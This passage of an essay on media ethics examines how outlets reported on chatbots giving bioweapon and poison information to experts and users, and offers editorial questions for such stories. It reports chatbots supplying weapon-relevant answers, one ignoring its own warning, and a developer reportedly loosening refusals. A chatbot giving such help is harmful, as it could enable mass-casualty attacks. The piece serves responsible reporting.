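A headline has even less room for caveats. The original says that chatbots told "scientists" how to make weapons, which hints that the users were experts. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) also carried the headline "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons", which leaves out the scientists and implies that the teaching is routine. Headlines can still be careful, as in The New York Times' later *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which attributes its claim to the company and includes the word "possible".

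### The Wall Street Journal's report on users

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) in Gizmodo. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. The company told the Journal that it refers queries to law enforcement when it judges them to be credible dangers.

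The Times investigation showed what chatbots could tell experts who pressed them. The Journal's evidence showed that people were also asking for such information outside tests, but not how many of them meant harm. A Romanian article, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, repeats the Journal's caveat that it was unclear whether users really wanted weapons or were only testing the chatbot's limits.

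The Journal's readers also had to take more on trust. The Journal reported that experts had judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", but attributed this to people familiar with the matter. The Times showed its transcripts to experts itself and named several of those it quoted, so other specialists can at least dispute their opinions.

Pearl reports that OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Readers therefore can't tell from "hundreds" how many people asked about biological weapons, only that they were a minority if OpenAI is right. The difference matters because a poisoner might kill several people, while people fear that a biological weapon could start a pandemic. A report by Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, omits OpenAI's statement and concentrates on biological weapons.

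The accounts also differ on simpler points. Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they had been arriving since that summer, and the Romanian article dates the conversations to early 2026. The Romanian article says people had put similar questions to other companies' chatbots, while Herald Business says those chatbots were "similarly vulnerable", which is a claim about how they answered.

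Several outlets reported a judgement about some answers as if it applied to all of them. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) called the answers "workable", and OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) called the instructions "detailed and accurate". The Russian headline of Life.ru's *WSJ* (2026) said that ChatGPT had taught users to make weapons of mass destruction, although the site's summary said only that the chatbot might have given them instructions.

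Neither Pearl nor The Decoder mentions the Journal withholding anything, so people who rely on them can't tell whether its editors removed hazardous details or why. Both accounts show how little of this material a reader needs, since they leave out the subjects of individual biological questions. Herald Business and the Romanian article repeat some of those subjects, which tells attackers what others have asked about but adds little to the story.

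The most useful findings in the Journal's report concern OpenAI's decisions and involve no biology. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI lowered its risk rating for GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The public can question these decisions without seeing the dangerous answers.

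### The complaint about headlines

Alarming headlines were common well before 2026. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) quoted one from Vox that said ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". They thought such headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them.

Their main objection is that a weapon requires more than information. Living organisms are hard to handle and behave unpredictably, so people learn to work with them through long trial and error. In their view, these skills are harder to acquire than materials. If biological weapons were easy to make, they argue, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

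Part of this criticism is out of date. Zhang and colleagues' results now count against the critics' 2024 claim that anyone with above-average search skills could find much, if not all, of what chatbots offered. The argument about practical skill has held up better, and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial supports it.

Lentzos and colleagues also describe a case in which publicity influenced governments. In 2023 the journal Science reported on an exercise in which MIT students asked chatbots how to obtain a dangerous virus. Many more reports followed and helped make senior policymakers aware of the issue. Later that year the British prime minister warned about AI and biological weapons, and an American executive order included a plan to study the problem. This supports the hope that coverage leads to action, but governments may have acted on an exaggerated idea of the danger. Lentzos and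 colleagues worry that debates about AI draw attention away from other risks, and recommend structured assessments by states or expert groups.

Their article shows how hard it is to criticise such a story without spreading it. They explain the students' exercise by listing the kinds of help the chatbots gave, but they could have made their point about hype with one sentence on the exercise and its result.

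### What press guidance covers

Guides to reporting on bioterrorism mostly prepare journalists for an attack. Next TV's *RTNDF Revises Bioterrorism Guide* describes a guide from an American foundation for broadcast journalists that was meant to help reporters publish accurate information quickly during an attack. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a media guide with a similar purpose, and says the guide isn't meant to tell journalists how to report. The public needs facts about a disease immediately during an attack, but an editor with a set of chatbot transcripts has time to consult experts and leave things out.

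Rules on crime reporting fit that situation better. The BBC's *Section 8 Crime and Anti-Social Behaviour* tells journalists not to include detailed descriptions of criminal techniques that could "encourage or enable" illegal behaviour, unless doing so is editorially justified and in the public interest. "Encourage" and "enable" roughly match the distinction between attention and content. The public interest test also applies to the description itself, so an important story doesn't automatically justify everything in it.

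Older BBC guidance on crime reconstructions, included in the documents of the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, advises against revealing detail that could make a crime "more effective". This test is stricter than one based on secrecy because it also covers public facts.

Guidance on covering terrorism focuses more on tone. According to the foreword to a handbook from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, quoted by IJNet, the media should consider their words and examples carefully because terrorism can provoke fear far greater than the actual risk. Coverage can also encourage people to copy a particular method, according to a British study reported in Professional Security's *Terrorism and mass media*.

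*Guidance Note on Reporting on Terrorism*, from New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority, tells broadcasters to use the extra time they have before follow-up coverage to review material again before reusing it. The note concerns broadcasts about terrorist attacks, but its advice suits chatbot stories just as well and would have improved several of the rewrites. An outlet that rewrites an investigation a few days later is not racing to break the news, and an earlier editor's decision to print an example doesn't show that repeating it is harmless.

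### Questions to ask about each detail

An editor could put these questions to the reporter, and to an outside expert where the answer requires biology:

- **What can readers judge with this detail that they couldn't judge without it?** The name of a pathogen rarely helps them decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The fact that a chatbot ignored its own warning does.
- **Could the detail encourage or enable an attack, and by whom?** The expert should consider both beginners and specialists.
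- **Would a more general description support the same point?** If so, the specific version needs its own justification.
- **Does the weakness still exist, in this model or another one?** The reporter should ask the developer before publication and allow time for a repair.
- **What did the experts check?** They may have found an answer plausible on the page without knowing whether anyone could carry it out.
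- **Why is a source withholding something?** Readers should know whether the reason is public safety, a contract or fear for a job.
- **Would this sentence still be accurate if another outlet copied it alone?** "A chatbot gave an expert partly wrong instructions" keeps its caveats when someone quotes it. A caveat six paragraphs later may not survive.
- **Does the headline claim more than the article?** If the evidence concerns experts, or mostly poisons, the headline should reflect that.
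- **When repeating another outlet's story, what has changed since it appeared?** The developer may have fixed the problem, or experts may have disputed the claim, and the new article may not need the example at all.
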